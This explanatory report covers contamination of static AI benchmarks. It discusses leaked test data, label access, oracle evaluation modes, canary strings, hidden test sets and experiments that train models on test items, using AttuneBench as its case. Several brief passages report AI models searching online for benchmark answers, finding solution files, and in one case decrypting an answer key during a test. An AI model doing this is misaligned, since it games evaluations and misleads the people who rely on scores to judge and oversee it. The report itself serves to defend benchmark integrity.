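# Contamination rules for static AI benchmarks: training on test data, access to labels, and reporting the evaluation mode

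## What a static benchmark measures and how outside information distorts it

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers that researchers use to score successive AI models. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and companies use them to choose between models. The scores measure the ability under test only if the model did not have the answers. Researchers call it contamination when information about the test answers reaches a model by some route other than that ability.

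Benchmark builders try to protect their scores with three rules: developers should not train a model on the test data, testers should keep the human labels away from the model, and anyone who publishes a score should state the test conditions. *AttuneBench* (2026), a collection of annotated conversations for testing the emotional intelligence of language models, has rules of this kind.

### Items, labels and what a score estimates

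A test item is a single question or problem, and the test set is all the items together. Each item has a label, which is the correct answer or a human judgment that serves as one. In an arithmetic benchmark the label is a number, while in a benchmark of conversations it might be a person's note of how a speaker felt. Software called the harness presents the items to the model, gives it any tools it may use, and collects its outputs for scoring.

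Machine learning researchers have long kept training data separate from test data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the principle this way: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

The separation matters because the answers to the benchmark questions are already known, and people want to know how a model will do on new questions of the same sort. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unwritten population of questions. The February 2026 *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A headline score measures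 benchmark accuracy, but most readers take it as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

A benchmark score, like any estimate from a sample, has a sampling error. For items scored right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A model that scores 60% on 200 items has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%. The error grows when items come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

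These error bars account for chance in which items were chosen, but not for the possibility that the model has already seen some of them. If it has, the test set is no longer a fair sample of unseen questions.

### Two routes for the answers, and a separate problem

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares contamination to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through the questions and the other with prior access to the answer key. The examiner can't tell them apart by their scores, and with a language model, the examiner also doesn't know what was in the training data.

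Angulo and colleagues first sort the ways answer information can reach a model by whether it came through training or during the test run. The training route can happen by accident, as when a crawler collects a web page containing the test set and the page ends up among billions of others in the training data. The first rule addresses the training route.

During a run, a model can get the answers from the test setup itself. A badly built harness might include the label in the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments for outside evaluators, lists two more cases: models that search for benchmark answers online, and models that find solution files left in the testing environment. The second rule covers these leaks. It also places the duty on different people, because a leak through training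 depends on what data the developer trained the model on, while a leak during a run depends on how someone set up that run. A benchmark's builders cannot vouch for every future evaluator.

Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by means other than the claimed capability. A chemistry test should give a model credit for having learned the boiling point of ethanol from a textbook, but the test no longer measures chemistry if the model has learned that the answer to question 14 is B.

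The third rule covers information that an evaluator supplies on purpose. Researchers use the term "oracle condition" for a setup in which the model gets correct or privileged information that a deployed system would have to infer or do without. For example, if a model replies poorly to people in distress, a researcher might give it each person's own account of their feelings to find out whether it fails at reading the emotion or at writing the reply. This is a sensible experiment, but the score measures how well the model replies when it has been told how the person feels, and users will seldom tell it that.

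The remedy here is to disclose the evaluation mode, meaning the conditions of the run and especially the information the model received. AttuneBench has three modes: Default (200 conversations), Verbose (50), and Omniscient (25). The International Network advises evaluators to match test conditions to real use as far as is practical. Even an accurate score from a mode that provides more information can be the wrong one to use when deciding whether to deploy the model.

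### How much leaked items add to a score

For leaked items the arithmetic is short. Let p be the share of test items the model has seen, a its true accuracy (what it would score on items it has not seen), and m its accuracy on the items it has seen. Then:

reported accuracy = (1 − p) × a + p × m

The inflation, the part of the score that is due to the leak, is p × (m − a).

Suppose a test has 200 items, with a = 60%, m = 95% and p = 10%. The model has seen 20 items and gets 19 of them right. It gets 108 of the other 180 right, for a total of 127, or 63.5%. Without the leak, we would expect the same model to get 120 right, or 60%. The leak adds 3.5 points, which is about one standard error, so someone who knows only the 63.5% score can't tell whether the seven extra correct answers came from the leak or from chance.

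A larger test does not correct this error. With 20,000 items the standard error shrinks to about a third of a percentage point, but the score is still centred on the wrong value. The reader cannot work out the true accuracy from the score, because the formula has three unknowns and the score is the only known figure. A clean model with a true accuracy of 63.5% would produce the same score, and so would a model with a true accuracy of 32% that had seen half the test. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives a formal version of this result for backtests, in which models "forecast" events that have already happened. It shows that the scores alone confine the inflation to an interval, and that more data does not narrow it.

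Searches of training corpora give some indication of p in practice. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large public corpora for text from well-known benchmarks. In one corpus, DCLM-baseline, it found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge. These percentages are the shares of items available to learn from, since a model may not retain everything in its corpus.

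*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured something closer to retention. It gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a test question, let them keep writing past the answer, and counted the other test items they reproduced complete with answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the share reproduced was 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was zero for the DeepSeek model and 85.4% for the ERNIE model. A model may remember items that it does not recite, so these figures are better read as a lower bound on p.

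The same experimenters then rescored each model with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the suite fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last among the four. This deliberately harsh correction removes the p × m term and leaves (1 − p) × a, which is lower than a whenever anything has leaked. The model in the worked example would get 54%, six points below its true accuracy. On HumanEval, ERNIE fell from 100% to 3.66%, which is six problems out of 164, too few to show much about how well a model can program.

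The gap between m and a also varies. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Mistral model with and without leaked MMLU items. The copy trained without them scored 45.1% on those items. A copy trained on each item once scored 61.7%, and one trained on each item three times scored 89.2%. At p = 10%, training on each leaked item once would add 1.7 points to a benchmark score, and training on each three times would add 4.4.

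The formula also assumes that leaked items are as hard as the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they tend to be easier, because specialists write the hard items in controlled settings and those items circulate less. Suppose the model in the example would have got 80% of its 20 leaked items right without the leak. The leak then adds only 1.5 points to its score, although the gap between seen and unseen items is still 35 points. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the same point about audits that compare a model's accuracy on items that look familiar to it with its accuracy on other items, and proposes matching the two groups for difficulty first.

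Whether a model has "seen" a test item is a matter of degree. In the backtesting study, half of the leaked signal produced three quarters of the full inflation. *LeakScale* (2026), an experimental study of exposure to benchmark items, found effects that extended beyond the exact wording, so exposure may also have raised scores on some items that an auditor would count as unseen.

Chai and colleagues extend the formula to cover removing leaked items from the benchmark, with terms for the leaked items a detector misses and the clean items it wrongly discards. If a detector misses half of the leaked items in the worked example and discards a tenth of the clean ones, the score falls from 63.5% to 62.0%, which leaves more than half of the inflation.

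### Evidence from outside the score

Since a score does not reveal p or m, researchers have to look elsewhere, and what they can learn depends on where they look.

In controlled experiments, researchers train copies of a model with and without the test items and compare the results. This directly measures the effect of contamination, but only for models the researchers trained themselves. Checking whether a particular commercial model has seen a particular benchmark requires an audit of the finished model, which gives weaker evidence. *LeakScale* points out that searches of training data and tests of a model's behavior can estimate whether contact occurred, but not how many points it added. Some audits reword the items and check whether accuracy drops. *CleanScore* (2026) adds that these audits detect only the part of contamination that is tied to the original wording.

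Leaks during a run can leave clearer evidence. A transcript that shows a model opening a page containing the answers leaves little to infer, though the finding applies only to that run. For the third rule, the useful evidence comes from evaluators running the same models with and without the extra information. Surveys of published reports show whether readers of a score received enough detail to judge it.

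### Public, hidden and renewed test sets

A fixed public test set is the kind most exposed to contamination, and its exposure grows with time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A developer who excludes the original file can still train on the copies, or on the outputs of another model that was trained on the benchmark.

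Builders still publish their test sets, for good reasons. Anyone can rerun a public test, and every model is tested on the same items, so a score from this year can be compared with one from three years ago. Outsiders can also read the items and find the bad ones. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) names reproducible research and fair comparison as benefits to weigh against the risk of contamination.

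Hiding the test set gives up part of this. In the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation program, NIST (2026) offers to act as a neutral third party. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on data that it does not release. The public then has to trust NIST, and Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private sets make independent verification harder. Regularly renewing the test items limits the time in which a leak can do damage, but new items take a lot of work to write, and a change in a model's score may then reflect a change in the test.

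Some builders compromise by publishing the questions and withholding the labels. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, instead keeps its live items private and publishes its method, results and some sample items that never count toward a score.

Scores on a public test set are not always inflated. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, has a public half and a private half. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public items. This is good evidence against a leak that favored particular models, but a leak that helped all models equally would be harder to detect because the public items might simply look easier.

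A hidden test set prevents only one of the five types of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish, the direct leak of test items into training data. Their example is a private benchmark in clinical genomics whose builders wrote the items from published case reports. The items never leaked, but the reports were on the web, and a model could have learned the answers there. Keeping the test set private also doesn't prevent a harness from passing the labels to the model, or a score from being published without its evaluation mode.

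## The rules benchmark builders have written

AttuneBench has its own version of each of the three rules, which cover training on test data, access to labels, and reporting the evaluation mode.

### AttuneBench's conversations and labels

Two California firms, Pareto and Thoughtful Lab, built *AttuneBench* from 200 conversations between people and chatbots. The participants were eleven adults living in the United States, all native English speakers. Software assigned each participant a random topic, such as debt or making friends, and connected them to one of eight language models without identifying it. The builders asked participants to draw on their own lives rather than play a role, though some later said they had described past events as if they were current.

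The participants then labeled their own conversations. They rated 20 emotions on a seven-point scale before and after talking, and could tag any turn where their mood shifted. For each turn, they answered at least ten yes/no questions about the chatbot's reply, such as whether it asked a follow-up question. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted. The chatbot used those preferences to write a second reply. The participant then wrote a third and compared all three. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* reports more than 50,000 annotations in total.

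These labels record what one person felt and wanted, and people do not reproduce such judgments perfectly. Weeks after one participant had labeled a conversation, the builders asked them to predict their own labels. They matched about 80% of the yes/no preferences and 60% of the choices between replies. This was only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that a model matching nearly every label would not have inferred them from the conversation alone.

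A model under test reads each conversation one turn at a time and cannot see later turns. At each turn it drafts its own reply, which a second language model grades. It then predicts the emotions the participant tagged, both answers to each yes/no question, and the participant's ranking of the three replies. After the last turn it predicts the participant's closing mood and overall ratings of the chatbot. The headline score runs from 0 to 100, with 24% from emotion predictions, 49% from the turn-by-turn judgments and preferences, and 27% from the predictions about the whole conversation. The grade for the drafted replies does not count toward the headline score.

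In Default mode the model has only the conversation and the questions. In Verbose mode it has the same information about the participant, and the harness also records the model's reasoning. In Omniscient mode the model also receives the participant's mood ratings from before the conversation and a psychological profile covering personality, well-being and the results of screening questionnaires for conditions such as depression and ADHD.

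Omniscient mode is an oracle condition, since a chatbot in use would rarely have such a file on the person it was talking to. Despite the mode's name, the labels stay hidden, but some of the extra information comes close to a label. The opening mood ratings use the same scale as the closing ratings that the model has to predict, and copying them would be a good guess in the 78 of 200 conversations where the builders found no meaningful shift in mood.

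### Four guidelines that nobody enforces

*AttuneBench* lists four usage guidelines and gives the reasons for them in an appendix.

**No training on the data.** The main text mentions only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The appendix extends the rule to models "otherwise trained" on the conversations, annotations or metadata. The wider wording is more useful because a developer could collect the dataset in a web crawl and train on it without fine-tuning. The builders worry that a later model might seem to solve the benchmark when it has only memorized it.

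**The model may not see the human annotations during a test.** It is supposed to infer what the participant felt, and the annotations would give it the answer. Read literally, this guideline conflicts with Omniscient mode, because the appendix bars all human annotations, which would include the opening mood ratings that the mode uses. The builders presumably mean only the annotations that serve as answers. Anyone writing a new harness for the benchmark would need to know exactly which annotations are barred.

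**Reporting the evaluation mode.** AttuneBench's primary benchmark is its Default mode, which the *Leaderboard* uses as the main basis for comparison. Researchers may publish results from the other modes, but may not present them as the primary score without qualification. According to the appendix, an Omniscient headline score hides that the model had background information a deployed system would lack. This reason does not apply to Verbose mode, which gives the model no extra information. A better reason to qualify Verbose scores is their smaller sample, a quarter of the conversations.

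**No test set contamination.** The builders collected the conversations through March 2026 and did not release the full set before publishing the paper, so models trained before then are fairly safe from contamination. For later models, the builders encourage users to verify that the model has not trained on "substantively similar" content. Few users could do this, because commercial developers seldom publish their training data. The guideline also does not define "similar." The conversations cover topics such as breakups, sleep and hobbies, and any large web corpus contains many discussions of those. Knowing how people talk about a breakup is arguably part of emotional intelligence, in which case Angulo and colleagues would not count learning it as contamination.

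None of the guidelines covers test data leaking during testing. A run involves about 24 requests per conversation, and requests to a commercial model go to a company's servers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) treats test data as compromised once someone has sent it to a company that may train on it. With AttuneBench, the company would receive the conversations and the three candidate replies, but not the participant's choice among them.

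The builders describe the guidelines as "not technically enforced" and call them the expected standard for published results. They ask anyone who deviates, for example by fine-tuning on the dataset, to say so and justify it. Researchers can therefore break any of the four rules if they disclose it, and because nobody checks, they can also break them without disclosing it.

### What the license allows

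The builders released the AttuneBench dataset under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that permits anyone to copy, share and adapt the material for any purpose, including a commercial one, if they credit the source and indicate any changes. The license does not prohibit training AI models, so a company that trained on the conversations and gave proper credit would go against the guidelines without breaching the license. Anyone may also repost the conversations in plain text or merge them into a larger collection.

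Jacovi and colleagues recommend releasing encrypted datasets under a license with a No Derivatives clause, such as CC BY-ND 4.0, which forbids distributing altered versions. They want the clause to keep people from reposting the decrypted text. They admit that in some countries a decrypted copy may not legally count as an altered version, and they expect the clause to guide cooperative people more than to support a lawsuit. They also suggest custom license terms, which could, for example, forbid training outright or forbid sending the data to AI companies that do not promise to exclude it from training.

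Organizers of machine learning contests can set stricter terms, because entrants have to accept them. The trading firm Optiver sponsored a contest with $100,000 in prizes on the contest platform Kaggle and restricted the data to "competition use only." An organizer can withhold a prize from an entrant who breaks the terms, but the builder of a free public benchmark has no comparable way to penalize a company that downloads it and breaks the rules.

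### Canary strings

A license also doesn't stop crawlers, which collect files regardless of their terms, so some builders put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for AI benchmarks, gives two uses for the string. Developers can search their training data for it and delete the documents that contain it, and builders can check whether a finished model can reproduce it.

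The practice of adding a canary string to benchmark data comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tasks published in 2022. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later builders included the BIG-bench string in their own benchmarks so that developers who filtered out BIG-bench would also remove their data. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of analog circuits, still includes the BIG-bench string in every circuit description it releases and uses an automatic check to confirm this. AttuneBench's guidelines do not mention canary strings.

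The original string has a poor record. The post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have reproduced it. Jacovi and colleagues note that OpenAI found BIG-bench too compromised to use in evaluating GPT-4.

Reciting a benchmark's canary string does not prove that a model trained on test items, because people also quote the string when discussing benchmarks. Google does not filter by canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that those methods are weaker, since they could miss benchmarks Google had not thought of, or transcripts of models working through test problems. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the string is there, which should catch the transcripts too. If so, Gemini 3 Pro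 could have learned the string from pages without test questions. However, outsiders can't inspect Google's filter, while anyone can ask a model for a canary string. The commenter would use both methods.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same canary, a 28-character token, in its public repository and on every private test item. If a model reproduces the token, its developer may have trained on the public repository. If the developer never had access to the repository, the builders conclude that the private items leaked. But it is hard to know that a developer never had access, since the builders published the token so that crawlers would collect it. A second token, used only on the private items, would show more directly whether those items had leaked.

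The first version of the AgentFairBench paper named a token but did not say what counted as reproducing it. The current version has two steps. The maintainer first searches the model's output for the exact token, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. The second step looks for near misses by comparing the token with each stretch of output of the same length:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

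The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. A copy with one wrong character out of 28 would have a similarity of about 0.96.

A canary string can't protect text that was public before the benchmark existed. *SGAnalog* takes its circuits from open chip designs on GitHub and acknowledges that its canary marks only the benchmark's own files. Its baseline runs give the models no tools, so they can't look anything up during the test.

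### Encryption and hidden answers

Jacovi and colleagues propose keeping crawlers from reading test data by putting it in a password-protected archive and publishing the password alongside. A crawler then collects only encrypted data, though a person can still open the archive in seconds. They warn that ordinary compression is not enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

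Encrypting test data assumes "sincere actors," meaning developers who want clean test data and will not cheat. It also fails if one careless person uploads the decrypted text. Models can now get past this kind of barrier themselves, and one has decrypted an answer key during a test.

A builder can instead publish the questions and keep the answers private. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this for the nine language tasks in *GLUE*. Researchers ran models on the test questions and uploaded the predictions to a website, which returned a score. In the public copy of the data, every test label is −1. One user of the dataset site Hugging Face reported this as an error in the thread *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset*, and learned that the real labels were not public. Wang and colleagues had assembled GLUE from existing datasets, and only four of the nine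 had privately held test data, so the protection was uneven.

When benchmark questions are public, a developer can also have people answer them. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a company might do this by accident, labeling benchmark questions without knowing where they came from. Contest organizers forbid labeling test data by hand. A reply on the forum of DrivenData, a contest platform, quoted official rules that let entrants annotate the training data if they submitted the annotations with their solution, but barred them from adding manual annotations to the test data. Kaggle's standard rules contain a similar ban on hand-labeling.

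### Hidden questions

SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, hides both its test questions and their answers, so teams send in their models and the organizers run them. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes the procedure. A team first gets its code working on a public development set, and the organizers then run the same code on the hidden test set. They can later rerun old entries on new questions. The process is laborious because every team's program needs its own settings and supporting software. Google's *Submit to the EfficientQA leaderboard* describes a similar arrangement for a question-answering contest, in which entrants submit each system as a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run.

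Hidden test sets suited academic teams, who could hand over their code. Companies seldom hand over their large commercial models, so the evaluator has to send them the questions, which reveals the test to the company being assessed. Jacovi and colleagues advise evaluators not to send the questions until the company offers a way to exclude test data from training. OpenAI already offered this for some requests in March 2023.

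The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes TRUCE, a cryptographic system that keeps both the test data and the model's parameters confidential during the same run. According to the survey, such methods need extra computation and fail if someone exposes a private key.

Hidden tests also depend on researchers using them. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets at random from a site that hosts leaderboards. For each dataset, they found an average of 4.2 models whose developers had cited it but reported results on the public development set instead of submitting to the leaderboard.

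Builders in 2026 often hide part of a test and publish the rest, as with AgentFairBench's private items and GIM's private half. Some evaluation datasets on Hugging Face now require visitors to fill in a form with their contact details. Jacovi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such forms could keep crawlers out, when builders were not using them for that purpose. The forms do not affect what people do with the data after they download it.

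Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word). The model needs only these numbers and one further vector to write an answer, whereas ordinary training needs the original words. A builder could therefore release the numbers for each question instead of its words, with the answers in plain text. Since one model can't use another's numbers directly, the builder would compute them with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would translate them for the model under test.

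The proposal works only if nobody can turn the numbers back into words, which looks doubtful. In a standard model, the first layer's keys depend only on each token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the anchor model could compare these keys with those for every token in its vocabulary and probably recover the question. It might even be enough to have the anchor model repeat the text the numbers encode.

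### Declared categories and checks

Organizers who can't prevent outside help can ask entrants to declare it. In TREC, a series of search system evaluations that NIST has run since 1992, teams mark each run as automatic or manual, depending on whether a person intervened. WMT, the annual machine translation evaluation, has had a constrained track for systems trained only on data that the organizers specify. Both schemes allow the extra help but keep the results separate, much as AttuneBench does with its modes. Both rely on teams to describe their own work accurately.

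Under DrivenData's rule, entrants should get the same model if they rerun their training code with different test data, or with none. Someone could therefore check whether a team trained on the test set by rerunning its code and comparing the models. The rule also covers less obvious breaches, such as pseudo-labeling, in which a team trains its model on guesses about the test answers.

Some contests have had less clear rules. In a DrivenData forum thread titled *Pseudo labeling*, one entrant had already spent time on the technique before an organizer explained that it was not allowed. Another entrant complained that the rules had not said so.

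The DrivenData check requires the training code, the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. An organizer can get all three for a small contest model, but an outside evaluator of a commercial language model normally has none of them. Outsiders can rely only on the developers' statements to determine whether the eleven models on AttuneBench's leaderboard complied with the first guideline.

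*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) lists several lines of research into stronger assurances. In one, a developer would commit to a dataset before training and later publish proofs that every training step used only data consistent with that commitment. In another, training would take place inside sealed hardware that certifies which code it is running. Such proofs depend on exact matching, and changing a few words of a text changes its digital fingerprint completely. A developer could therefore prove that the AttuneBench files were absent from the training data even if a lightly edited copy was present.

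Jacovi and colleagues assume, unless shown otherwise, that a model trained on any test data a crawler could have reached. They assume the same of any model built from that model's weights or outputs. AttuneBench's conversations and labels are on a public site, so by this standard it is already compromised for any model whose training data includes web pages collected after the benchmark's release. This is a cautious way to decide which scores to trust, but it does not show whether a particular developer broke the rule or how many points a breach would have added.

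## Controlled experiments that train models on test data

Researchers have deliberately trained models on test data to measure how many points this adds to their scores. Chai and colleagues did so with their Mistral models. Other researchers have varied how many copies of the test data they included and at what stage of training, or reworded the questions afterwards to see whether the gain remained.

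### The number of copies

Accidental leaks mostly happen in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of a large corpus. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, imitated such leaks by scattering questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text of small language models. Each model's training text included some questions four times, others twelve, and so on up to 144, while 10,000 questions were left out. The researchers could therefore score a single model at each number of repetitions.

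The method works only if no question gives away the answer to another. The researchers found near-duplicate questions, or questions that contained the answer to another, in all the commonly used benchmarks. They filtered out the near-duplicates before training.

Accuracy (%) by number of copies in the training text:

| Model size (parameters) | None | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
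| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

All four models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularized it. Four copies of the test data added 6 points to the smallest model's score and nearly 16 to the largest's. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points. In preliminary runs, one copy often changed scores by one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

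These figures are the gap between seen and unseen items, so a partial leak would add less to a headline score.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how contamination affects tests in which a model writes out a solution instead of choosing one. They used MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems, each with a worked solution. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, with a separate model for each number of copies.

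With up to about ten copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, which is almost zero for models this small. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The contrast with multiple choice makes sense, because a slight preference for the correct option is enough to get a multiple-choice question right, but a model reciting a solution has to reproduce tens or hundreds of tokens correctly.

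The threshold of 100 copies can't be applied to a large commercial model, because 100 copies would be a much smaller share of its training text. One copy of the MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text in these experiments and a fifth of the smallest model's. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the reported size for Llama 3 70B, they would make up about a thousandth of one percent.

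Schaeffer and colleagues also found a bug in EleutherAI's widely used LM Evaluation Harness. The harness had been giving MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%. They helped fix the bug, and warn that some MATH scores obtained with the harness before late August 2025 may be wrong.

### Why one copy seemed to beat unlimited computing power

A single copy of MATH barely changed the models' scores, but it did change their loss. Loss measures how improbable a model finds the reference solutions, token by token, and lower is better. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve, known as a scaling law, that relates the loss L to the computing power C spent on pretraining:

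L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

The last term shrinks toward zero as C grows, so E(R) is the loss that the curve predicts for a model with unlimited computing power. For uncontaminated training text, E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that, so by this estimate, adding one copy reduced the loss more than unlimited computing power would have without contamination.

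The conclusion assumes that the curve keeps its shape as compute grows without limit, but the researchers fitted it to models whose training compute differs by a factor of about 100. If the loss is in the usual unit (nats per token), a floor of 3.594 means that even an infinitely large clean model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 36. That is hard to believe, because today's large models solve most MATH problems. The floor probably reflects these small models and their training text more than any real limit.

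The result shows that one copy leaves a measurable trace in a small model. The trace was too weak to help the model write correct solutions, so the score alone would not have revealed it.

### Memorized solutions

To test whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote some versions of the test problems with new wording but the same numbers, and others with the same wording but new numbers. Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less (at most two of 5,000 problems), even for models trained on 316 copies of the original problems.

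The uncontaminated models did no better on the altered problems. Models of this size can hardly do competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from the same copies.

Recitation also broke down when models sampled their output more randomly. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, the accuracy of models that had seen 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models. Models that had seen ten copies or fewer had very low scores to begin with, and these fell by only about half.

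Raising the temperature reduced accuracy most on long solutions. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies of the test data, going from temperature 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A simple calculation gives a similar pattern. If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token of a memorized solution, it will reproduce 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only about 2% of the time.

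The 99% example treats every token as equally hard. In practice, a model predicts the later tokens of a memorized text more reliably than the earlier ones, and the researchers describe the loss at token t as roughly E + A × t^(−α). If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the model can recite a solution of any length. Raising the temperature works like lowering α and can make long recitations fail again.

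Companies that test models at low temperatures would see little of this fragility. A benchmark with short answers would also give a memorizing model fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Forgetting

Further training on other text can gradually remove the accuracy gain from seeing test questions. Bordt and colleagues showed a 124-million-parameter model all its test questions during one early stretch of training, then continued with new text. After about 2.5 billion more tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal amount for this model, accuracy was still higher on the questions it had seen, however often they had been repeated. After five times that amount, even questions seen 144 times gave no advantage.

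When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the gap in loss between seen and unseen questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions clustered near the end. Copies scattered over many web pages would probably be spread through training in a similar way.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment with the same benchmark questions and also found substantial forgetting, but the questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage after five multiples of further training. The researchers suspect that this group of questions was easier. If so, the problem comes from varying the number of copies between questions within one model. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided it by training a separate model for each number of copies.

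Forgetting also happens in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and added four copies of four benchmarks to its training text. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued for 13% of the remaining training, which removed 87% of the gain. The model kept an advantage of about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and no significant advantage on the other two. A smaller version of OLMo forgot at the same rate once the researchers adjusted for its size, which suggests that a model with six times as many parameters needs about six times as much new text to forget.

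The results on MATH are consistent with this. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The extra text lowered the clean models' loss on the test set and raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones.

Nobody can afford to repeat such experiments at the scale of the largest models, so Bordt and colleagues looked for a quantity that they could calculate instead. Developers commonly use a technique called weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an early update that survives to the end is the product of all the later shrinkages:

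w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

λ is the decay setting and γ is the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each step. With λ = 0.1 and a constant γ of 0.0003, for example, about 5% of an update would remain after 100,000 further steps. Forgetting in the small models was faster than this formula predicts.

The researchers applied the formula to published training settings and estimated that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call the method heuristic, and they had to assume the decay setting for Llama. Even if the estimate is right, test data leaked into the remaining 90% of Llama's training data could still leave some trace.

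### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found that this later training can bring back contamination that seemed to have gone.

The researchers extended the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters by 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks) into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then gave both kinds of model the same further training on clean practice problems. In nearly every case, the contaminated models then scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones,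 and in one case 4 points higher.

Whether the contaminated models' lead extended beyond the leaked benchmarks depended on the type of further training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, they did better than clean models only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two benchmarks that had not leaked, one of which, GSMPlus, consists of altered GSM8K problems. Part of the gain was therefore real skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items were good practice material and that having seen the exact format of the test prompt helped.

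The gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the researchers' formula gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points on the difference between two models scoring between 40% and 60%. That margin leaves out chance variation between training runs. The consistency of the gaps across models and tasks is better evidence than any single gap.

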